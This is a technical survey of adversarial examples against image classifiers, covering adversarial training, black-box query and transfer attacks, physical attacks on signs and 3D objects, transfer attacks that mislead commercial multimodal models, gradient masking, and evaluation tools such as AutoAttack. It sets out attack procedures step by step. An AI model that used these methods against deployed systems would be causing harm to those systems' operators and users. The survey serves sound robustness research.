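CIFAR-100 has the same kind of pictures as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. Only two of the matched robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point. The true drop in accuracy may be larger than these averages, since some robust models were trained on extra data that the ordinary ones didn't have.

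If Ilyas and colleagues are right about non-robust features, adversarial training should reduce accuracy somewhat, because it teaches the network not to use those features.

### Adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

The PGD attack used in adversarial training has barely changed since 2017. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses 10 PGD steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, with the familiar budget of 8/255. The training loss is usually TRADES, introduced in 2019, which adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered image to a penalty for any difference between the network's probabilities for the unaltered and altered images. The weight of the penalty controls how much ordinary accuracy the network gives up for robustness.

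The largest change is in the data. PGD training suffers from robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images declines while the training loss continues to fall. This is a slow decline, unlike the sudden collapse of single-step training. The most effective remedy so far has been to add millions of artificial images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. CIFAR-10 itself has only 50,000 training images. Huang and colleagues list these results for the method without their own addition:

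| Artificial images | Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The rows also differ in network size and length of training, so the extra images don't account for the whole improvement. The middle two rows use the same network, but the second of them trained for three times as many epochs.

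Huang and colleagues also train the classifier to represent each adversarial image much as the diffusion model represents the original. With 20 million artificial images, this raised AutoAttack accuracy from 67.3% to 67.9% and ordinary accuracy from 92.4% to 93.2%. For ImageNet, they start with a network already trained on a large collection of unlabelled images, instead of random weights, and then train it adversarially with a budget of 4/255. The network that did best under attack scored 56.4% on attacked images and 76.3% on ordinary ones.

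More data won't raise these figures indefinitely. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites an earlier study of CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fooled people too. Low-quality artificial images also limited the gains. Pan and Yao excluded artificial data from their benchmark because some of the hundreds of millions of generated images may closely resemble the test images and so inflate the scores.

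## Do the attacks work without the model's weights or on physical objects?

FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack and PGD all need the model's weights to compute the input gradient, but companies that sell access to a classifier usually keep the weights secret. An attacker who wants to fool a camera can control the object in front of the lens but not the individual pixels. Starting in 2016, researchers tested how well these two obstacles protect against attacks.

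### Training a substitute

The surrogate models of the 2013 evasion attack needed training data similar to the target's. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* reduced the data needed to a handful of images by having the target label the rest:

1. Collect a few inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Ask the target for the label of each one, and train a substitute network on the answers.
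3. For every image x in the set, add a new image x + λ · sign(g), where g is the gradient of the substitute's output for the label that the target gave.
4. Return to step 2 with the larger set, which doubles in every round.
5. After several rounds, run FGSM on the substitute and send the results to the target.

The new images lie in the directions where the substitute's output changes fastest, so the target's labels for them help locate its decision boundaries. When the researchers queried the target with random noise instead, the substitutes learned nothing useful.

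"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" first targeted a network that MetaMind, an online service, had trained automatically on MNIST images the researchers uploaded. The service returned only labels. Starting from 150 MNIST test images, the researchers trained a substitute whose FGSM examples fooled the target 84.24% of the time at ε = 0.3. Even a poor classifier can evidently serve as the substitute. A second one, started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, classified only 67% of MNIST digits correctly after about 6,400 labels, but 78.72% of its adversarial examples fooled the target.

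Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial examples made with a logistic regression substitute, which took only 800 queries to train. An attacker needs to make these queries only once and can then alter any number of images. But the test was easy. The researchers had again trained the hosted models on MNIST, any wrong digit counted as a success, and a change of 0.3 is plainly visible. Both models also misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits, and Amazon's model was itself a logistic regression.

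The substitute can be a different kind of model from the target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested transfer between five kinds of model on MNIST in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the adversarial images made to fool a logistic regression. Deep networks were the hardest to fool this way, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27%, depending on which model the images were made for. A vote among all five models still misclassified up to 44% of the images.

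### Estimating the gradient from scores

Substitutes work much less well when the attacker wants a particular class. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, found that substitute attacks reached the chosen class in 7–27% of attempts on MNIST and 5–11% on CIFAR-10. Their own attack, also called ZOO, has no substitute. It is a score-based attack, which means that it needs the target's output probabilities, and it measures the slope for each pixel by trying two slightly different values:

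- Slope for pixel i ≈ (f with pixel i raised by h − f with pixel i lowered by h) / 2h, where h = 0.0001.

The function f is the Carlini-Wagner loss with log-probabilities in place of logits. In principle, this substitution does not weaken the attack, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits.

Estimating one full gradient for a photograph with 268,203 values would take 536,406 queries, so ZOO estimates the slopes for 128 values at a time and changes only those. On large photographs, it searches for a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to fit.

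ZOO made the model predict the attacker's chosen class in 98.9% of attempts on MNIST and 96.8% on CIFAR-10, with changes about as small as those of the white-box attack. On ImageNet, an untargeted version fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 photographs. It used up to 384,000 queries per image, and its changes were about three times as large as the white-box attack's. The full run of one targeted attack, chosen for its difficulty, took about five million queries to make the model classify a bagel as a grand piano.

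Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, sharply cut the number of queries by testing random directions across the whole image instead of single pixels. For each direction, the attack measures how fast the score changes and multiplies the direction by that rate. The average of the results estimates the gradient. For the earlier score of 3·x1 + 4·x2, the rate along (1, 1) is 7, which gives (7, 7), and the rate along (1, −1) is −1, which gives (−1, 1). Their average is (3, 4), the exact gradient.

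On a photograph, the attack tries far fewer directions than there are pixels, so its estimate of the gradient is rough. The estimate is good enough for PGD, which uses only the signs of the gradient and gets a new estimate at every step. With a budget of 0.05, the attack made the model assign a randomly chosen ImageNet class to 99.2% of 1,000 images, after 24,780 queries on average.

The same researchers also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a short list of labels with scores. The attacker's target label usually isn't on the list, so the attacker has no score to increase. The researchers therefore started from a picture of the target class and gradually changed it towards the original photograph, while keeping the target label on the list. The service labelled the resulting photograph of skiers "dog".

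### Following the boundary from labels alone

Some systems return only a label, without any score. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack for this case. It begins with an image that the model already gives the wrong label, such as random noise or, for a targeted attack, a photograph of the target class. It then repeats two moves:

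1. Take a small random step sideways, staying at the same distance from the original image.
2. Take a small step towards the original.

The attack keeps a step only if the model still mislabels the image, so the image moves along the boundary and gets closer to the original. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps keep the wrong label, the attack shortens them, because the boundary is too curved at that scale.

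The Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries to converge on the ImageNet network ResNet-50, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. Their final perturbations were similar in size, and an attacker can stop the Boundary Attack much sooner. In one targeted example, people saw only a cat in the image after about 10,000 queries, but the network still classified it as a Dalmatian.

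Brendel and his co-authors also attacked two commercial Clarifai models that recognise brands and celebrities. The models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly noticeable noise.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, adapted their own method to models that return only labels. They add random noise to the current image many times and use the number of times the model still returns the target label as a score. The table compares the query attacks on ImageNet.

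| Attack | What the attacker sees | Goal | Success | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO (2017) | All probabilities | Any wrong class | 88.9% | Up to 384,000 |
| Random directions (2018 version) | All probabilities | Chosen class | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) |
| Random directions (2018 version) | Top label and its probability | Chosen class | 93.6% | 49,624 (median) |
| Random directions (2018 version) | Top label | Chosen class | 90% | 2.7 million (median) |
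| Boundary Attack (2017) | Top label | Any wrong class | Starts from a success | About 1.2 million to converge |

At the time, Clarifai charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack using all the probabilities would cost about $22 per image, and the median attack using only labels about $6,500. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes an attack much more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

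### Through a camera

In the first large test of physical adversarial examples, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and altered ImageNet photographs on office paper and photographed the sheets with a phone. Software cropped each picture from the photo and gave it to Inception v3, the network that the attacks had been made for. The researchers held the phone by hand, pointed it roughly straight at the page and used normal indoor lighting. They measured a destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial examples that the network classified correctly after the printing and photographing. These are the results for ε = 16, with 102 randomly chosen images for each attack:

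| Attack | Accuracy on the altered files | Accuracy on photos of them | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterative least-likely-class method | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

Accuracy on photos of the clean images was 71–80%. Printing and photographing the adversarial images reversed the ranking of the attacks, so the strongest attack on the files became the weakest. Kurakin's group suggested that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which the camera destroys more easily. The results for images that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence support this. Among those images, the share of successful attacks that the camera undid fell to 5.1% for FGSM but rose to 60% for BIM. FGSM also needed a fairly large perturbation, since at ε = 2 the camera undid 61.1% of its successes.

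When tested one at a time, changes in brightness and contrast had little effect, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80–90% of the iterative attacks' successes.

Also in 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed spectacle frames that made a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else, either a particular person or anyone. Kurakin's group pointed out that this attack can change only the pixels on the frames, but by a large amount, while their own can change any pixel, but only slightly. Sharif's team also designed the frames to survive printing and photographing, which Kurakin's group did not try to do with its images.

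### Do changing viewpoints defeat the attack?

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving car is protected from altered road signs because its camera captures each sign from many distances and angles. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper, photographed them from two distances and ran YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects in a scene. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 29% of the signs altered with BIM and 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres, the figures were 27% and 28%, so the attack had almost no effect.

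This was weak evidence of safety, because the detector missed most of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, which left few detections for an attack to prevent. One attack worked better from further away. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 67% of clean signs and 47% of the signs that Lu's team had altered using FGSM against a sign classifier. At 1.5 metres, it detected 30% of the clean signs and 7% of the altered ones. None of the attacks had taken changes of viewpoint into account, either. Lu's team asked whether anyone could make an adversarial example that works under most viewing conditions, and suggested that such examples might otherwise be only a curiosity.

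Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered that question with a method called expectation over transformation. It includes the changes of viewpoint in the attack's objective:

- Choose x′ to maximise the average, over random transformations t, of ln P(target class | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)).

At each step, the attack draws a batch of random transformations, computes the gradient through each one and moves the input along the average. Suppose there are only two views and two input values. The target's score has the gradient (4, 3) in view A and (−4, 3) in view B. An attack on view A alone moves by (0.8, 0.6), which raises the score by 5 in view A but lowers it by 1.4 in view B. The average gradient is (0, 3), so the averaging attack moves by (0, 1) and raises the score by 3 in both views. If fooling the network takes a rise of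 5, the change must have a length of 1.67 instead of 1. Athalye's group found the same tendency in practice, with wider ranges of transformations requiring larger perturbations.

For a solid object, x is the colouring of its surface. Each transformation renders the object from a random angle and distance, with random lighting, camera noise and the colour errors of a 3D printer. Once the viewpoint is fixed, every pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient with respect to those colours is easy to compute.

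The researchers printed a turtle and a baseball, with the randomly chosen targets "rifle" and "espresso", and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. Inception v3 gave these answers:

| Object | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network had classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly. In a simulation with ten 3D models and 20 targets for each, the average success rate was 83.4%. The turtle showed that an attack can survive changes in viewpoint. It didn't settle the question for cars, because the attackers knew the network's weights and the network was a classifier rather than a detector.

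### Stop signs and detectors

In 2017, Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues altered physical stop signs to fool road-sign classifiers. In one version they covered the sign with a poster that looked like a faded stop sign, and in another they put stickers at chosen places. They photographed the signs from various distances and angles, filmed them from a moving car, and reported that the classifiers misread the signs.

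In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same pictures and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu's team pointed out that in the original experiment, each picture was cropped to the sign and shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels before being classified. Accurate cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to locate the sign, and its boxes are never exact, so a pattern would have to work in many positions within the box.

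The distinction is important, but Evtimov's team had designed the patterns to fool classifiers, so the test showed only that these patterns didn't transfer to detectors. Lu's team claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune. In December 2017, the team reported doing so in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*.

### Would anyone attack this way?

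By then, researchers were debating whether anyone would use such attacks rather than whether they were possible. In 2018, Justin Gilmer and others questioned whether it is realistic to assume that attackers limit themselves to changes that are small under a norm. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on security tests of deployed systems, found it unclear how that threat model applies to such systems and noted that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

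*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real attacks, mostly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. It describes some that wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wants and others that ordinary security measures would have largely prevented. Academics had carried out some of the attacks on working products without malice, and it wasn't clear who else would want to.

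In "Real attackers don't compute gradients", Apruzzese and others couldn't identify a single real attacker who did, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding for intrusion detection. Outsiders can't see an intrusion detection system's gradients or freely query it, and they can't change the features it measures separately because those features depend on one another. Simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical.

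This fits the history of spam, where misspellings and added words were enough to get past filters. It is good evidence of what attackers have usually needed to do, but weaker evidence of what they are capable of, because a successful evasion may leave no record of how the attacker found it.

### Commercial models that read images and text

Many commercial language models now accept images, and their makers keep the weights secret, so attackers rely mainly on transfer. Early results suggested that keeping the weights secret would protect against targeted attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites a 2017 study by Liu and others of large image classifiers, in which untargeted examples transferred easily but targeted ones rarely made another model give the attacker's chosen label.

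That limit no longer holds. In current tests, researchers alter one picture so that a model describes a different one, then score how closely the answer matches the target. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% over 1,000 pairs of pictures on five commercial models: three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The strongest earlier attack in the comparison scored 21.5 percentage points lower. On one GPT-5.6 version, the rate rose from 25.0% to 55.7%, so a model that resists existing attacks fairly well may not resist the next one.

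Newer models are not always harder to fool. The attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

Such percentages depend on how close a match counts as a success. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), four older attacks scored 0% on six commercial models when the similarity score had to reach 0.9. Their average similarity was at most 0.06, which means they hardly moved the models' descriptions towards the target, so the strict threshold isn't the only reason they failed.

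The effect also appears in the ordinary browser versions of these products. In examples from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described a panda as a dog, and a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. An attempt to make a waterbird pass for scissors worked only partly, shifting the descriptions towards metallic or scissor-like features. These examples were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often the attack works.

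Most of these attacks compute a new perturbation for every picture. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a harder task, in which a single perturbation has to steer any picture towards the same target. On pictures that weren't used to prepare the attack, they report success rates 23.7% higher on GPT-4o and 19.9% higher on Gemini 2.0 than those of the best earlier universal attack. An attacker could compute such a perturbation once and then add it to new pictures.

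## What does it prove when an attack fails?

A failed attack shows only that one search, with its particular loss, step size and starting points, found no adversarial example. A successful attack does prove that the network can be fooled, since anyone can give it the altered image, measure the change and see the wrong answer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe this as an asymmetry in which an attacker needs only one way past a defence, but a defender must show that no attack can succeed.

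Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper limit on a network's worst-case accuracy. If PGD leaves a network with 50% accuracy, its worst-case accuracy could be 50% or anything lower. Defensive distillation looked almost perfect by this measure, but a different attack later defeated it.

### Guarantees from below

A certified bound is a lower limit on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper limit. It relies on mathematical proofs that no perturbation up to a certain size, the certified radius, changes the network's answer for a given image. The bound is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius covers the whole perturbation budget.

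For one MNIST network tested by Croce and Hein, a proof gives a minimum for accuracy under attack, and the attacks themselves give a maximum. The network's designers had proved that it classifies at least 93.32% of the test images correctly under any L∞ change of up to 0.3. Croce and Hein's attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure is known to within 64 images in 10,000. The designers' own attacks had reduced it only to 96.38%, so they were too weak to give an accurate estimate, even though the network had a proven minimum.

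Such tight proofs are rare, because bounds calculated layer by layer become very loose in large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids the layers altogether and treats the network as a black box:

1. Make many copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Classify all the copies and return the most common answer.
3. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer. If p is above one half, no change to the image with an L2 length below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result of the vote.

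A small change to the original image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote can't change abruptly. The formula assumes the worst case for a given p, which is a flat decision boundary at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

The guarantee covers the vote, not the original network, and every answer requires many passes through the network. Because p is estimated from a sample, the guarantee holds only with a stated statistical confidence, usually very high. A radius of 0.58 is also small. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 1.74, three times as long. More noise would increase the radius if p stayed the same, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that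 provable defences couldn't yet compete with adversarial training against large perturbations on CIFAR-10. Most claims of robustness have therefore rested on failed attacks.

### Three ways to lose a gradient

Many of those attacks failed because of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop being useful although adversarial examples still exist. Sometimes this happens by accident during training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied defences whose design makes it unavoidable, which they called obfuscated gradients. They found three causes:

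- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence includes a step without a useful slope, such as rounding, or a calculation that is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence randomly alters the image or the network. A gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in. The chain rule then multiplies so many slopes that the result becomes uselessly small or large.

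They introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for shattered gradients. The attack runs the real defence to get the network's output, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that behaves similarly when calculating the gradient. If the step returns nearly the same image it received, the replacement can be a function that returns its input unchanged, which has a slope of 1.

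Suppose a defence rounds a single pixel to the nearest tenth, and the classifier answers correctly if the rounded value is above 0.45. The pixel starts at 0.62. Rounding has a slope of zero there, so ordinary gradient descent never changes the pixel. BPDA ignores the rounding when it calculates the slope, and lowers the pixel by, say, 0.03 per step. The first two steps change nothing, since 0.59 and 0.56 both round to 0.6. The sixth takes the pixel to 0.44, which rounds to 0.4, and the classifier answers incorrectly.

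The attack uses the smooth function only to calculate the gradient. When the researchers also used it to compute the output, the attack became much weaker against one defence and useless against another, presumably because it was then solving a slightly different problem.

For randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many runs, using expectation over transformation, a method Athalye had helped develop for physical objects. For vanishing and exploding gradients, they proposed searching over a different variable, chosen so that the repeated step doesn't change the resulting image and can be left out of the calculation. BPDA also worked on some of these defences.

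### Nine defences from one conference

They then tested the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, counting one detection method that its inventors hadn't intended as a defence. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients.

| Defence | How it works | Gradient problem | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
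| Input transformations (ImageNet) | Compresses, crops or reassembles the image | Shattered, partly stochastic | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images by their distances to their neighbours | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomly switches off units | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | 0% |
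| PixelDefend | Redraws the image with a generative model | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (MNIST) | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| PGD training | Trains on PGD examples | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds examples made for an earlier network | None found | 15% |

The dataset is CIFAR-10 unless the table lists another. Most tests allowed an L∞ change of 0.031, or about 8/255. The test of cascade training allowed 0.015, and the tests of Defense-GAN and the input transformations used a limit based on L2.

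The researchers judged that six of the seven defenses failed completely and that Defense-GAN failed partly. Defense-GAN held up as well as it did because it works imperfectly. The researchers found adversarial examples among the images that its generator can produce, and a perfect version of the defense would pass these on unchanged. The actual version searches for the nearest generated image but doesn't quite find it, and this error disrupts the attack.

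The attacks did not refute the claims made for PGD training or cascade training. But the claimed accuracy of cascade training was only 16% at a perturbation budget of 0.015, while PGD training kept over 70% at the same budget.

Thermometer encoding shows how a masked gradient can also spoil adversarial training. With ten levels, the encoding turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, with a 1 for each tenth that the value exceeds. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy at ε = 0.031. BPDA replaced the jumps between 0 and 1 with gradual slopes and reduced accuracy to 30%, well below what PGD training achieves without the encoding. (The BPDA paper says that rounding the slopes down gives back the encoding, but it must mean rounding up.) The network had trained against an attack that couldn't handle the encoding, so it never learned to resist attacks like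 BPDA.

The inventors of random resizing considered an attack that averages over many sizes and positions but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Their strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy on images that the network had originally classified correctly. The averaging attack reduced that to 0%, even though it counted as a success only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten.

### Warning signs, and a defence that showed none

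The 2018 paper lists five signs that a defence may be masking its gradients, none of which should appear if the attacks are working properly.

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack should do better, so it has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation doesn't reach 100% success. Given enough room, an attacker can replace the image altogether.
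- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't lead to more successes.

The second sign had appeared in the original evaluation of thermometer encoding. Images made to fool a different adversarially trained network reduced the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the paper's white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

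Athalye's group warned that the signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of the signs as proof of real robustness. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample in parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and learns how much to add. Its inventors had tested it and found none of the five signs. Popovic's group compared adversarially trained networks with and without the noise on ImageNet photographs. They tested ResNet-50 on 100 classes and DeiT-S, a transformer, on all 1,000. The table gives the networks' accuracy.

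| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | With noise, PGD | With noise, PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

The noise seems to help against ordinary PGD, by almost 10 points in one case. But the networks with noise do worse than those without it once the attacker averages each gradient over several runs (25 for ResNet-50 and 5 for DeiT-S). Popovic and colleagues recommend adding this test to the checklist, but concede that the longer list may still miss some cases. Although a warning sign is a good reason to doubt a defence, the absence of all five is only weak evidence in its favour.

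### Attacks designed for one defence

Attackers design an adaptive attack after a defence is complete, using full knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. Almost no papers on new defences included such a test in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether the newer defences were therefore robust, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen from leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed.

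They picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the thirteen aren't a random sample. But they reported on every defence they picked, and the inventors of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, while those of the thirteenth didn't reply. None of the attacks required a new technique. The original evaluators had often reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without considering what kind of attack the new defence required.

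The *k*-winners-take-all defence breaks gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps only the *k* largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs survive, so the loss jumps between levels, and the gradient describes only the small flat area around the current point. Its inventors claimed 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope over a wider area from 20,000 random perturbations at every step. After 100 steps, or about two million evaluations per image, accuracy was 0.16%, so the defence had undone the benefit of the adversarial training.

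Another of the thirteen, "The Odds are Odd", tries to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to each image. It measures how much the noise shrinks the predicted class's logit lead over each rival class, and it rejects the image if any lead shrinks too much. An ordinary photograph might have a lead of 8 that falls to 7 with noise. An image from the Carlini-Wagner attack sits right on the decision boundary, so its lead might fall from 0 to −5. PGD pushes an image far into the wrong class, where its lead might fall from 30 to 10. Both drops are much larger than the photograph's, so the defense would reject both adversarial images.

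Tramèr's group aimed for something more ordinary. They took an unaltered image from another class and used PGD to make the logits of the attacked image match it:

- Minimise ‖Z(x′) − Z(xt)‖², where xt is the ordinary image from the target class.

The defence's inventors had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10. It caught 17% of the new examples, and a more elaborate version with ten kinds of noise caught 10%. When the attackers also averaged their objective over the noise, the defence caught none.

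One defence applied the exponential function to its outputs and then took the logarithm, which gives back the original numbers but makes the gradients unstable. Removing this step was enough to break the defence.

Tramèr and colleagues also give a reason to distrust evaluations that rely on transfer. Even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. Because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Others have since begun to test AI agents on this work with AutoAdvExBench (2025), a benchmark that uses published defences as tasks.

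### AutoAttack

A month after that paper appeared, Croce and Hein proposed an automatic test anyway, as a minimum standard for new defences. They argued that ordinary PGD overstates robustness mainly because it uses a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

With a fixed step, the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, so extra iterations make the attack look thorough without making it stronger. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to carry a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, and decides for itself when to take smaller ones. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these is true:

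- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last check, and the best loss hasn't improved since.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point found so far. The long first stage explores the allowed region, and the later stages refine the best result.

The second change concerns the loss. To avoid the vanishing gradients that large logits cause with cross-entropy, Croce and Hein introduced DLR (the difference of logits ratio), the rescaled form of the logit margin:

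- DLR = −(Zy − the highest logit of any wrong class) / (the highest logit − the third highest)

For logits of 10, 6 and 2, with the first class correct, DLR is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves DLR at −0.5, but cross-entropy drops from about 0.02 to a value so small that a computer stores it as zero. DLR becomes positive only when the network misclassifies the input.

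Changing the loss lowered accuracy more than switching from fixed-step PGD to APGD did. Across 43 models trained for L∞ robustness, average accuracy under attack was 54.8% with the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.0% with APGD, both using cross-entropy. When APGD used DLR instead, average accuracy was 48.5%.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and counts an image as correctly classified only if it survives all of them:

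- APGD with cross-entropy.
- APGD with a targeted form of DLR, run against nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, also run against nine classes.
- Square Attack, a score-based black-box attack that tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image and no gradients.

Two attacks that each fool half the images may fool different halves, so the combination can be far stronger than either part. It also helps when one part fails completely. These are some of Croce and Hein's results for CIFAR-10 defences, identified by the researchers who proposed them:

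| Defence | Accuracy its inventors reported | APGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and others) | 47.0% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.4% | 66.9% | 36.5% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.6% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| *k*-winners-take-all (Xiao and others) | 52.4% | 40.0% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Pang and others | 31.4% | 89.5% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

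AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of 48 of the 49 non-random models below the reported figures. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining model, the inventors' own attack had lowered accuracy by 0.03 points more, but it had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each. The accuracy of the PGD-trained model was only 3 points lower than reported, and the most robust networks all used variations of PGD training.

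The row for *k*-winners-take-all shows the limits of an automatic test. AutoAttack exposed most of the exaggeration in the defence's reported accuracy but left 18.5%, while the attack that Tramèr's group designed for this defence left 0.16%. The two groups may not have tested exactly the same trained network. RobustBench, the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, and aims to list the lowest accuracy found. Its organisers argue that an automatic test is mostly accurate if the leaderboard restricts the kinds of model that may enter. That seems a reasonable compromise, since adaptive attacks take too much expert time to design for every new network, but unusual defences still need individual study.

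### The records

Bunzel lists the most robust network in each part of RobustBench as of July 2026. The table compares these networks with early adversarially trained networks from Croce and Hein's tests. The figures are accuracies under AutoAttack, except in the last column.

| Dataset and budget | Early network | Record | Record holder's accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 44.0% (2017) | 75.3% | 93.6% |
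| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 69.2% (2019) | 87.3% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 28.4% (2019) | 44.8% | 75.1% |
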